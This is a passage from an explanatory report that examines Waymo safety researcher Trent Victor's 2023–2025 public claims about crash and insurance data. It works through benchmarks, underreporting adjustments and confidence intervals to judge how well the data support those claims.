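# Trent Victor's public statements on Waymo's crash and insurance data, 2023 to 2025

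## Victor's role at Waymo and how its crash comparisons work

Trent Victor is director of safety research and best practices at Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Between 2023 and 2025, he explained to reporters what Waymo's crash and insurance records showed and how confident the company could be in those findings. Waymo's central claim is that its cars hurt fewer people per mile than human drivers do in the same places. Judging that claim requires knowing what counts as a crash and, what is harder to establish, how often human drivers have them.

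Victor came to Waymo from the car industry. According to Swiss Re's profile, *Trent Victor Director of Safety Research and Best Practices at Waymo*, he was senior technical leader at the Volvo Cars Safety Centre and an adjunct professor at Chalmers, the technical university in Gothenburg, and at the University of Iowa. Chalmers' research page, *Trent Victor*, lists an analysis from 2013 to 2015 of the SHRP2 Naturalistic Driving Study, in which American researchers put cameras and sensors in ordinary people's cars and recorded their everyday driving. The project is directly relevant to his later work because such recordings capture minor collisions that nobody reports to the police.

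Victor oversees Waymo's safety publications, according to the ITU's speaker page, *Trent Victor*, and has co-written the main ones. These include the insurance study by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023), *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*; its larger successor, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*; and the crash study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. He therefore helped produce the results he explained to the public. He has also presented them to specialists, for instance at a December 2023 seminar at SAFER (2023), a Swedish traffic-safety research center. Mauricio Peña, the chief safety officer, also spoke for the company on the subject. He came from Boeing and Virgin Orbit and, according to Waymo's *Mauricio Peña*, oversees all of its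 safety teams, including safety research.

### Crashes, miles and the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers first calculate how many crashes its cars had per million miles. They use only rider-only miles, which are driven on public roads with no human behind the wheel, because a test specialist in the driver's seat might prevent a crash that the software would have had. They then estimate a human benchmark, which is the crash or claim rate expected of human drivers in the same areas. If Waymo's rate is 1 crash per million miles and the benchmark is 4, its cars had 75% fewer crashes per mile.

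The term "rider-only" is slightly misleading, because the cars drive many of these miles empty. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. It examined 64 driverless Waymo crashes that the researchers judged serious enough for a police report, and the Waymo was empty in 31 of them. This affects the rate of injury crashes, which are crashes with any reported injury, however minor and whoever was at fault, because nobody inside an empty car can be hurt. Of the 31 crashes with an empty Waymo, 25 damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 with somebody aboard. Having fewer people at risk may well benefit the public, as Teoh and colleagues allow, but it is not evidence of better driving.

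No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage. Waymo does so voluntarily, which is why the comparisons are nearly always about Waymo. Without mileage, researchers can still compare the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does. This method can show that a certain type makes up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, but not how often those cars crash.

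Teoh and colleagues calculated the human crash rate from police reports. Between 2021 and 2024, human drivers in Waymo's four cities had 900,509 involvements in police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. A collision between two human drivers counts as two involvements because the Waymo figure also counts vehicles rather than crashes. The researchers excluded crashes and miles on interstates and freeways because Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use them.

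The average combines very different city rates, 4.63 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.40 in San Francisco. Some of the difference may come from reporting rules, since the damage threshold for a police report was $300 in Arizona and $1,000 in California. Either way, a national average would be a poor benchmark for a fleet that did most of its driving in two cities. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the broader point that dividing by miles fixes the main problem with raw counts, but the validity of the result still depends on how researchers build the benchmark and on whether the places and driving conditions match.

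The choice of human drivers for comparison is also debatable. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers, who do the same job. The more usual benchmark covers all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues defend it as a measure of how people actually drive, but warn that beating it does not by itself make a car "safe." Waymo also has a stricter standard, which appears in Victor's slides from about 2024, *Carefully managing risk as we scale*. It is a computer model of a sober driver who never looks away from the developing conflict and gets the best outcome of braking alone, braking while steering left, or braking while steering right. Waymo's researchers compared the model with their software in reconstructions of individual fatal collisions. These comparisons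 test how well a person could have driven, but do not produce a crash rate per mile.

### Comparing like with like

One of Victor's slides, titled "Valid Comparison: Crash Inclusion Criteria," compares Waymo's crash data with "status quo" data from human drivers and shows the reduction as the difference between them. The comparison is valid only if the same rule determines which events are included in each dataset.

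Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers are reported under very different rules. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator's Standing General Order has required Waymo and other companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until an amendment took effect in June 2025, the order covered almost any physical contact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries go unreported.

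Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal records, from mid-2021 to the end of 2024, on cars operated by Waymo, its competitors Cruise and Zoox, and some smaller companies. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those with a human driving, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. This left 736 with usable descriptions. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the event to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They concluded that 159 of the events, or 22%, would or might have been reported. Dividing the raw records by miles and comparing the result with police statistics would therefore have made the cars look several times worse than they were.

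The researchers admit that sorting crashes by reading about them is subjective. They could partly check their coding against federal records, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they had coded as clearly reportable and 16% of those they had coded as not.

Waymo's researchers have also used an underreporting adjustment, which raises the human crash rate to account for crashes people never report. For example, if a third of injury crashes go unreported, multiplying the police count by 1.5 gives the total. Too large an adjustment makes Waymo look safer relative to human drivers than it is. The method also assumes, as Teoh and colleagues observe, that unreported human crashes resemble the minor crashes Waymo must report. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by counting only crashes that are hard to hide, such as those in which an airbag deployed, but this leaves a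 much smaller sample, and sample size was already a problem for Waymo in 2023.

### Crash reports and liability claims

Crash reports count a crash regardless of who caused it. If another driver runs into a Waymo stopped at a red light, the crash looks much the same in the records as if the Waymo had run the light. Teoh and colleagues thought the automated vehicle was the likely main contributor in only 23 of their 159 reportable crashes. This does not make the comparison unfair, because the human benchmark also includes many drivers who were not at fault. But a rate based on crash reports measures how often the cars are in crashes, so it can't be used to work out how often they cause them.

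Insurance records come closer than crash counts to showing who caused a collision. A liability claim is a demand for payment, for property damage or bodily injury, from a party held responsible for a crash. Di Lillo and colleagues (2023) use these claims to measure who causes collisions, reasoning that insurers design their procedures to assess how much each party contributed. They compared claims against Waymo with a baseline for privately owned cars from the reinsurer Swiss Re, matched by mileage and zip code. Victor's slides label the crash results "all collisions" and the insurance results "Waymo contribution to crashes."

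An insurance claim is an imperfect measure of responsibility. People sometimes claim against a driver who did nothing wrong, and some injured people never claim. A rich company whose name is on the car might also attract claims that a private motorist would not. Teoh and colleagues note that insurance data are hard to get, whereas police records are available to researchers from across the country. Outsiders can therefore redo a crash study more easily than an insurance study. When the two kinds of study agree, that is some evidence that their findings are right, because errors in police reporting and errors in claiming have different causes.

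### The first million miles

The paper that Waymo released in February 2023, with Victor as first author, is a good place to see the method at work, because the numbers are small enough to follow by hand. Waymo's cars had passed one million rider-only miles that January, in San Francisco and Phoenix among other places. (By August 2026 the total was above 200 million, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).)

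In those million miles, the cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects, and nobody reported an injury. According to Waymo's announcement, *First Million Rider-Only Miles*, two of the 20 met the criteria of the Crash Investigation Sampling System, a federal database of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. In the more severe of the two, a driver who was looking at a phone while approaching a red light ran into the back of a Waymo. The other 18 were minor. In one, a driver backed out of a parking space into a Waymo that was waiting for its passenger, and in another, the wind blew a plastic sign stand against a car. In more than half of the 20 contacts, a human driver hit a stationary Waymo. None of the contacts happened at an intersection or involved a pedestrian or cyclist.

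The result depends on which events are counted. Twenty contacts in a million miles is four to eight times the rate of police-reported crashes that Teoh and colleagues later calculated for human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco. Two crashes in a million miles is below the human rate in either city. The second comparison is much fairer, though it favors Waymo, because the federal database includes only crashes that require a tow, and most police-reported crashes do not. Waymo itself said that a valid comparison must "apply the same requirements" to both sides, and suggested counting only events that a human driver would typically report.

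Even with the right events, one million miles would be too few to establish the injury rate. Based on Teoh and colleagues' figures, human drivers in Phoenix and San Francisco had about 1.3 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Drivers with that rate would have about a 27% chance of completing a million miles without an injury crash. Raising the rate by half to allow for unreported injuries still leaves a chance of about 14%. Researchers generally call a difference statistically significant only if it would have less than a 5% chance of arising when the two true rates were equal.

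A confidence interval gives the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, usually at the 95% level. For no injury crashes in a million miles, the interval runs from zero to about 3.7 per million, so a car nearly three times as dangerous as the human drivers around it could have had the same record. Waymo would have needed close to three million miles without an injury crash, or more than four million with one, to rule out the human rate of 1.3 per million. The count of two tow-away crashes is no more certain, with an interval of about 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles.

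An effect on deaths was even harder to detect. Human drivers in Waymo's cities were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so almost any driver would complete one million miles without one. Waymo nevertheless presented the results as further evidence that its system was "effective today in reducing injuries and fatalities," a stronger claim than the results supported.

Hawkins's *Waymo’s driverless cars were involved in two crashes*, The Verge's report of the announcement, quoted Waymo spokesperson Peña and did not mention Victor. Peña was more careful than the announcement, saying that the data "suggests" the system is reducing the likelihood of serious crashes. Hawkins wrote that there was scant data to prove fully automated vehicles safer than human drivers and no standard way to evaluate them, which was correct based on one million miles of driving.

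## 2023: Victor calls Waymo's cars safer than human drivers

In September 2023, Swiss Re and Waymo published their insurance study of the 3,868,506 rider-only miles Waymo had driven in San Francisco and Phoenix by August 1, nearly four times the distance covered in February's paper. Di Lillo and colleagues found no bodily injury claims against Waymo, compared with a human benchmark of 1.11 per million miles. Property damage claims came to 0.78 per million miles, 76% below the benchmark of 3.26.

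### "So little data"

Victor told a reporter it was interesting that "we were able to show statistical significance with so little data." He attributed this to Swiss Re's "very robust baselines" and Waymo's "incredible safety performance."

The claim of statistical significance is correct. At 1.11 claims per million miles, human drivers would have had about 4.3 injury claims over the same distance. If claims arise independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e^(−4.3), or about 1.4%, well under the usual 5% threshold.

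The size of the reduction is much less certain. For zero claims over this distance, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to 0.95 claims per million miles, and the top of that range is only 14% below the human benchmark. The 100% reduction observed over those 3.9 million miles is therefore a poor estimate of what would happen over the next 3.9 million. A car with half the human claim rate would have had no claims over this distance about 12% of the time. Di Lillo and colleagues called a difference significant only if the two confidence intervals did not overlap. A single injury claim would have made the result non-significant by that test, because it would have raised the top of Waymo's interval to 1.44, above the benchmark.

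The property damage result drew less attention but is stronger evidence. Waymo had three property damage claims where human drivers would have had about 12.6, and the chance of three or fewer at the human rate is roughly 1 in 700. Even for this result, the plausible reduction in claims ranges from 30% to 95%.

Victor's first reason is correct but limited. Swiss Re's data covered more than 600,000 claims and 125 billion miles, so the interval around the human injury rate was narrow, from 1.10 to 1.12, and nearly all the statistical uncertainty came from Waymo's side. The benchmark could still be wrong, because Swiss Re's records showed how long it had covered each car, not how far the car had gone, and the researchers had to estimate mileage from government averages. They used statewide averages instead of urban ones because the statewide averages gave a lower human claim rate, which made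 the test harder for Waymo. They also had to assign claims by where the car's owner lived, and they could not remove freeway claims, although Waymo's driverless cars largely did not use freeways. They expected both problems to have little effect. Still, if the true human injury rate were 15% lower than the benchmark, the injury result would no longer be statistically significant.

The second reason, Waymo's performance, is less impressive when compared with another group in the same study. Waymo's trained specialists had driven its cars by hand for 14.4 million miles. Their injury claim rate was 0.55 per million miles, 45% below the public's (though that difference was not significant), and their property damage rate was 34% lower. At the specialists' rate, the driverless cars would have had about two injury claims, so having none proves little. The confidence intervals for the driverless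 cars and the specialists overlap for both kinds of claim. The comparison is rough because the two groups split their miles differently between the two cities, but it suggests that the study had enough data to show a difference between Waymo's software and the average motorist, but not between the software and a careful professional.

Waymo also had data from 35.2 million miles in which the software drove and a specialist was ready to take over. Injury claims in that much larger sample were 92% below the benchmark. That result is good evidence about the software and the specialist together, but it can't show what the software would have done alone.

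In its September announcement, Waymo (2023) made bolder claims than Victor had. It called the cars "significantly safer" and said the technology had "completely eliminated" bodily injury claims. Most readers take "significantly safer" to mean much safer, but the injury result showed only that the rate was probably lower. Victor, by mentioning "so little data", at least told the public that the sample was small.

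A person could also be hurt in a crash without appearing in the claims data. In July, before the study's cutoff, a Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, braked for a fallen branch, which led to a three-car pileup that injured its passenger. Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* says it is unclear why this injury did not appear in the insurance results. The passenger may never have claimed against Waymo, or Waymo may not have been expected to pay, since Di Lillo and colleagues counted only claims that had led, or were likely to lead, to a payment. After the cutoff, Waymo reported three more injury crashes to the federal regulator, according to Electrek's *Waymo says its self driving cars are safer than human drivers* (2023).

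### Shladover's objections

Steven Shladover, a research engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that Waymo had released the study's results without the details researchers would need to examine it. Waymo called the raw data "proprietary." He was also disappointed that the study combined data from San Francisco and Phoenix, which he considered very different places to drive. The data also covered different periods, starting in March 2019 in Phoenix and March 2022 in San Francisco.

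The researchers weighted the human benchmark by Waymo's mileage in each city, so combining the cities did not by itself bias the comparison, but it kept readers from seeing whether the cars had done well in both. Waymo had a statistical reason to combine them. Under the study's test, a record of zero claims is significant only if human drivers would have had about 3.7 or more. The expected total was 4.3, so if the cities had been tested separately, at least one, and quite possibly both, would have been below that threshold.

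Waymo's next study, in December, largely addressed these objections. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) used crash reports that anyone can download from the federal regulator. They listed the crashes they had included, published separate results for each city and explained how to reproduce their confidence intervals. Outsiders still had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and they still could not check the September study because its insurance records remained private.

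The two tests also overlap, since more than half of the 7.14 million rider-only miles Waymo had driven by the end of October were already in the September study. Their agreement does little to rule out luck, because a lucky run before August would have improved both results.

### Three injury crashes in 7.1 million miles

The December study, which Victor also co-authored, included three crashes with a reported injury: the one in Tempe and two others. In August, an SUV rear-ended a Waymo that was slowing to a stop at an intersection, and then left the scene. In October, in Chandler, Arizona, a fast-approaching car rear-ended a Waymo that was accelerating to avoid it. Kusano described all three injuries as minor. The two rear-end collisions counted against Waymo because the study included crashes regardless of fault.

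Waymo reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% below the human benchmark of 2.78. At the benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 20 injury crashes over the same 7.14 million miles. Subtracting Waymo's three gives the "17 fewer injuries" that Waymo (2023) announced, although the figure counts crashes, and one crash can injure several people. Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 2.1 per million miles, 57% below the benchmark of 4.85. It had 15 such crashes, compared with about 35 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

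About a third of those 20 expected injury crashes come from the underreporting adjustment. Without it, the human rates were 1.29 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 3.79 in San Francisco. Multiplying each rate by Waymo's mileage in that city gives 6.9 and 6.7 expected crashes, or about 13.6 in total. The researchers then assumed, based on a federal estimate, that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing by the remaining 68% raises the total to about 20.

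The table shows how the reduction changes with the adjustment and in the 2024 peer-reviewed version of the study. That version includes a fourth injury crash in the same miles and uses slightly different benchmarks.

| Type of crash | Version | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, adjusted | December 2023 | 3 | 20 | 85% |
| Injury, unadjusted | December 2023 | 3 | 13 to 14 | 78% |
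| Injury, adjusted | Peer-reviewed | 4 | 20 | 80% |
| Injury, unadjusted | Peer-reviewed | 4 | 14 | 71% |
| Police-reported | December 2023 | 15 | 35 | 57% |
| Police-reported | Peer-reviewed | 15 | 33 | 55% |

The reduction is large in every row. Even without the adjustment, drivers who would normally have 13 or 14 injury crashes would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of having three or fewer. The cars therefore look safer with or without the adjustment, which changes only the size of the difference. David Zuby of the IIHS thought the true human rate lay between the adjusted and unadjusted figures. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because one extra crash took the headline figure from 85% to 80%, and the confidence interval around that 80% runs from 44% to 96%. The interval for police-reported crashes runs from 22% to 77%.

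The results for each city show why Shladover had wanted them reported separately. San Francisco accounted for only a quarter of Waymo's miles but about half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because the human injury rate there was about three times that of Phoenix. In the peer-reviewed version, Waymo had one injury crash in San Francisco where human drivers would have had about ten, a clearly statistically significant difference. In Phoenix it had three where they would have had nearly ten, which narrowly missed significance. Waymo's December announcement had called its cars significantly better in both cities, but after the fourth crash was counted, that was no longer true for injuries in Phoenix, where the cars had driven most of their miles.

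### Victor's wish to be judged apart from Cruise

Waymo released the study while its main competitor was in crisis. On October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) recounts that the taxi then rolled 20 feet to the curb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. California regulators concluded that Cruise had not been fully truthful about the crash and fined it. By the time Waymo's study came out, Cruise had suspended driverless service nationwide, lost its chief executive and laid off 24% of its workforce. General Motors closed Cruise a year later.

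Hawkins reports in *Waymo has 7.1 million driverless miles* that Waymo called the timing of its study a coincidence. But Victor told reporters that Waymo wanted to give "a clearer picture to allow the people to see the difference" between itself and other companies, and added that "we are scaling responsibly."

The December study could not show that difference, because Kusano and colleagues had mileage only for Waymo. Shladover's work supported Victor on this point. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, he and a co-author calculated crash rates in San Francisco from public records. Waymo's driverless cars had 14.1 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's had 58.6 in its pilot program and 63.9 in its later commercial service. These rates cover both minor and serious crashes and are based on about one million Waymo miles and three-quarters of a million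 Cruise miles, but a fourfold gap is unlikely to be due to chance. In the same paper, human Uber drivers had 15.5 crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was only 9% lower, and the researchers had too few driverless miles to test the difference.

Crash rates can't show whether Waymo is "scaling responsibly," because that is a claim about management. Waymo's rider-only total rose from 3.9 million to 7.1 million miles in the three months between the two studies' cutoffs. Growth that fast may be responsible, but a good record on past miles does not establish that the next expansion will be safe. Kusano and colleagues similarly argued in their paper that a company can't use after-the-fact studies to determine whether a system is safe before first deploying it.

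### What "in the areas we operate" left out

Victor's most direct claim that December was that Waymo's cars were "definitely safer than human drivers in the areas we operate." The limit to those areas is very important because the cars ran day and night but only inside fixed zones, in parking lots and on surface streets with speed limits of up to 50 mph. They did not carry passengers on freeways without a specialist behind the wheel. They drove in light rain and light fog, but not in heavy rain, thick fog or blowing sand.

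The researchers left out human freeway driving too, so the comparison was fair, but the study did not show how the cars would do on freeways. The researchers matched human crashes to Waymo's by county, type of vehicle and type of road, but not by weather, so the human rate includes some driving in storms that Waymo's cars avoided. This probably makes little difference in Phoenix and San Francisco, but it would matter more in a city with hard winters.

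The study supports no conclusion about Los Angeles because Waymo's cars had driven only 46,700 rider-only miles there. They had one collision. Over that distance, human drivers would be expected to have only about 0.1 injury crashes.

Victor's phrase limits the claim to certain places but omits what the cars did not do there. Waymo wrote in its announcement that its driverless cars did not use freeways and had driven too few miles in Los Angeles for a significant result. It added that being safer than human drivers in aggregate is "not sufficient on its own." Scanlon told Hawkins that the aim was to estimate how human drivers would have fared "under similar conditions." Hawkins told readers about the lack of highway driving and the shortage of data on fatal crashes. The paper describes the limits on weather and explains that Waymo had too few miles to compare serious injuries or deaths. Victor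 co-wrote the paper, but a newspaper reader who saw only his quotation would not have learned of these limits.

Victor also compared the technology with seat belts. The comparison was ambitious for 2023, because decades of evidence show that seat belts reduce deaths and serious injuries, and Waymo's cars had not yet driven enough miles to show whether they did the same.

Whether Waymo's cars are safer also depends on which crashes count. The study supports Victor's claim for injury and police-reported crashes, but Kusano and colleagues called their results inconclusive for crashes with any damage at all. Waymo's moving cars had 63 of these, or 8.8 per million miles, against an adjusted human benchmark of 9.67, and no difference was well within the confidence interval. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate was 57% above the benchmark, just short of statistical significance. But it was 70% below a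 different benchmark, based on ride-hail cars in the city fitted with recording equipment. The two estimates of how often human drivers crash in San Francisco differ by a factor of six. Part of the problem is that many of these crashes are minor. In about half of Waymo's 63, the impact changed neither vehicle's speed by as much as 1 mph.

The ride-hail benchmark came from Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan and her colleagues, who recorded 5.6 million miles of driving with support from General Motors and Cruise. Flannagan told Hawkins that Waymo's study was "the strongest evidence I've seen yet" that automated cars crash less often than people. But she thought whether this made them "safer than humans" was a more complicated question, and in 2023 she would not call the cars safer outright because they had not driven enough miles. She and Victor did not disagree about the crash counts.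 Victor was willing to say "definitely safer" based on fewer injury and police-reported crashes, most of them minor. Flannagan's caution makes more sense if "safer" also covers the rare crashes that kill or maim, because 7.1 million miles of driving had provided almost no evidence about them.

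## 2024 and 2025: Victor's answer to the demand for more miles

By the end of June 2024, Waymo's cars had driven 22.2 million rider-only miles, three times the distance in the December 2023 study. That September, the company opened a public website comparing its crash rates with the human benchmark, which it planned to update as the federal regulator released new crash reports. Victor told The Verge that being trusted "matters a lot to us."

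### The public data site

The most useful information on the site was the mileage, which federal crash records leave out. Waymo reported 15.4 million miles in Phoenix, 5.9 million in San Francisco, 855,000 in Los Angeles and 14,000 in Austin (Hawkins, *Waymo thinks it can overcome robotaxi skepticism with lots of safety data*). Anyone could now divide the number of publicly reported crashes by those miles to check the company's calculations. Victor invited people to "see what we did, extend it, look at it through new lenses." In its announcement, Waymo (2024) also urged the regulator to collect mileage from every company, which would let researchers make the same comparison for its competitors.

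In the first results, the reduction in injury crashes was 73%, down from 85% in December 2023, and the reduction in police-reported crashes was 48%, down from 57%. Both new figures fall well inside the confidence intervals around the earlier ones, which were based on a handful of injury crashes, so the change does not mean that the cars had become worse.

Waymo also added a measure of crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. It had 84% fewer of these than the human benchmark, or 26 fewer (about 5 instead of 31). Because there were so few events, the plausible reduction ranges from 62% to 95%. The measure has the advantage of needing no adjustment for underreporting.

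Another new figure was that in 43% of Waymo's reported crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. This helps readers interpret the raw crash counts, but it is not evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers, because nobody has a reliable figure for how often people have such minor collisions.

### Two injury claims in 25.3 million miles

In December 2024, Waymo and Swiss Re published a much larger version of their insurance study, covering 25.3 million rider-only miles up to July 31. Waymo had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 human drivers would have had, and two bodily injury claims, 92% fewer than the 26 human drivers would have had.

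With only two injury claims, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.01 to 0.29 claims per million miles. But even the top of that interval is far below the human benchmark of about 1.03, and the plausible reduction in injury claims is 72% to 99%. For property damage claims, it is 78% to 95%. Two more injury claims would still have left Waymo 85% below the benchmark, whereas one would have undone the result of the first Swiss Re study.

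That margin matters because both injury claims were still open when the study came out, and people sometimes file claims months after a crash. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and a co-author of the first study, told NBC Bay Area that claims are "not a perfect metric", because insurers pay out for many reasons besides responsibility. Gode also called them "a very, very good metric."

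The larger sample also helps show whether the software does better than a careful professional, a question the 2023 study left open. Waymo's trained specialists, driving by hand, had 0.55 injury claims per million miles. At that rate, the driverless cars would have had about 14 claims instead of two. The specialists' rate is based on only about eight claims, but even allowing for that, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups drove in different years and in different mixes of cities.

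Swiss Re also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, many of which have automatic braking or lane-departure warnings. Waymo's cars are fairly new, so if the benchmark were full of old cars, some of the benefit of a modern car would be attributed to the software. Against the newer cars, Waymo's reductions were 86% for property damage claims and 90% for injury claims. The newer-car benchmark implies about 20 expected injury claims instead of 26, so the newness of Waymo's cars accounts for only a small part of its advantage.

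### "Putting doubt into people's minds"

Victor called the result "a very significant safety step forward" and said, "I think this should be celebrated." NBC's reporters raised the common objection that 25 million miles is a tiny fraction of the more than 3 trillion Americans drive each year, and said some experts want to see more. Victor replied, "That's a way of sort of deferring or putting doubt into people's minds." He said that what was needed was "evidence that is scientifically sound."

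This correctly answers the objection about the fraction. Statistical confidence depends almost entirely on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference, and hardly at all on the size of the larger group. Waymo illustrates this on its data site with 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million miles. Its reduction in these crashes would be statistically significant even if the human benchmark came from only 10 million miles of driving, and once the benchmark has 100 million, adding billions more barely changes the confidence interval.

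But Victor had co-written a paper that gives a better reason to ask for more miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that minor collisions are much more frequent than severe ones, so fewer miles are needed to draw conclusions about them. Its 6.1 million miles of driving with a specialist on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two lowest grades of severity. By the same reasoning, 25 million miles can be enough to answer a question about injury claims but not one about deaths. Someone who asked for more miles in December 2024 might have been stalling or asking about deaths, and Victor's answer does not distinguish between the two.

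Victor also told NBC that he knew of nobody "anywhere close to the scientific rigor behind our data." That was hard to dispute for published crash rates, since no competitor released the mileage needed to calculate one. But the claim is about measurement, and a company that publishes nothing may have safe or dangerous cars.

In January 2025 a Canadian insurance website ran an article under Victor's byline, *Waymo is safer than even the most advanced human-driven vehicles* (Victor, 2025). Its text is nearly identical to Waymo's December announcement, *New Swiss Re study* (2024), so it is best read as Waymo's position. The headline overstates the result, because the newest cars in the comparison were from model year 2021.

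The article also calls the study strong evidence that Waymo had "no responsibility in the vast majority of the collisions" involving its cars. NBC put the number of collisions at 241 over the study period, so at most 11 of them, or 5%, led to a claim counted in the study. But a Waymo could be at fault in a collision that led to no claim. Many of the collisions were too minor for anyone to file one, and when a Waymo damages only itself, no third party has a loss to claim for.

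Reviews of individual crashes provide better support. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reviewed 38 serious crashes from July 2024 to February 2025 and concluded that a large majority were not Waymo's fault, even if three unclear cases were all counted against the company. The review had to rely partly on Waymo's own summaries.

### How many miles a claim about deaths would take

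*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that about 1.37 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2021, and about 1.34 in 2022. At the 2021 rate, 25.3 million miles of human driving would involve about 0.35 deaths on average, with a 71% chance of none. A record of no deaths over that distance is therefore almost no evidence that a driving system is safer than human drivers.

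To show a lower death rate than human drivers at 95% confidence, Waymo would have to drive far enough without a death that human drivers would have less than a 5% chance of doing the same. That distance is where human drivers would be expected to have three deaths, since e^(−3) is about 5%. At 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles, it is about 219 million miles. A single Waymo death would raise the requirement to about 346 million. Even a car that halved the death rate could easily fail this test, because it would have only about a 22% chance of driving 219 million miles without a death.

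The national rate is only a rough guide because it counts people killed, while Waymo's studies count vehicles in crashes, and because it includes rural roads, freeways, trucks and motorcycles. Rates also vary widely by city and type of road. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that human drivers on surface streets in Memphis were in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of those in Boston, and that across the 50 largest urban areas the rate on surface streets was 2.3 times that on freeways. A national average is roughly three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's.

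A fairer standard is Teoh and colleagues' figure for Waymo's own cities, which is one fatal crash per 45 million miles for each driver. At that rate, human drivers would have been in 0.56 fatal crashes over 25.3 million miles, and Waymo would have needed to drive about 135 million miles without one. Victor's December figures covered far too few miles by either standard.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, had made a similar calculation in Safe Autonomy's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* on June 17, 2024. Koopman assumed that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so Waymo would need 300 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. The company was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. At five miles a ride, or 13 million miles a year, reaching that total would take 23 years. Koopman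 allowed for longer rides and settled on about 20 years without a death, assuming that no software update introduced a new fault. He called Waymo's statements that it was already saving lives "hype."

Koopman's estimate of 20 years turned out to be much too long. It counted only paid miles, but the cars also drive empty. Between October 2023 and June 2024 they were already covering rider-only miles at a rate of nearly 23 million a year, which would have cut the wait to about 13 years. The fleet then grew, and by June 2026 it was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026), and had covered 271.3 million in total. Koopman had specified "at current deployment rates" and expected growth, but still thought the question would stay open for many years.

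The other half of the condition was no deaths, but people died in at least two crashes involving Waymo's cars in 2025. The first was in San Francisco on January 19. In the second, on September 14, a motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona. The motorcycle hit the Waymo from behind as the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian, according to the crash report Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal regulator. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says* reported that nobody was in the Waymo and that the driver of another car involved fled. Nothing in that account suggests that the Waymo caused the death, but the crash still counts because these comparisons include crashes regardless of fault.

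At Teoh and colleagues' rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars had been in only those two, the record would be encouraging but just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, since human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. With a third crash, the comparable figure would be about 15%. Waymo acknowledges on its data site that there is "not enough Waymo VMT to detect statistical significance" for deaths, VMT being vehicle miles traveled.

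Waymo's other evidence on deaths comes from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver or the other with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but they don't measure how many have occurred.

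### From 56.7 million miles to 271 million

The next large study, by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million rider-only miles through January 2025. Victor co-wrote it but does not appear to have spoken to the press about it. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. There were two suspected serious injuries over the whole distance. The Verge reported that Waymo concluded "more miles are needed to draw statistical conclusions" about those, the same request that Victor had described as a way of sowing doubt.

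It was arguably too careful. Waymo has since published a human rate of 0.21 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance. Waymo's two is clearly fewer, but far too few to break down by type of crash.

By June 2026 the numbers were much more certain. The table gives approximate counts calculated from Waymo's published reductions, and the last row uses Teoh and colleagues' rate.

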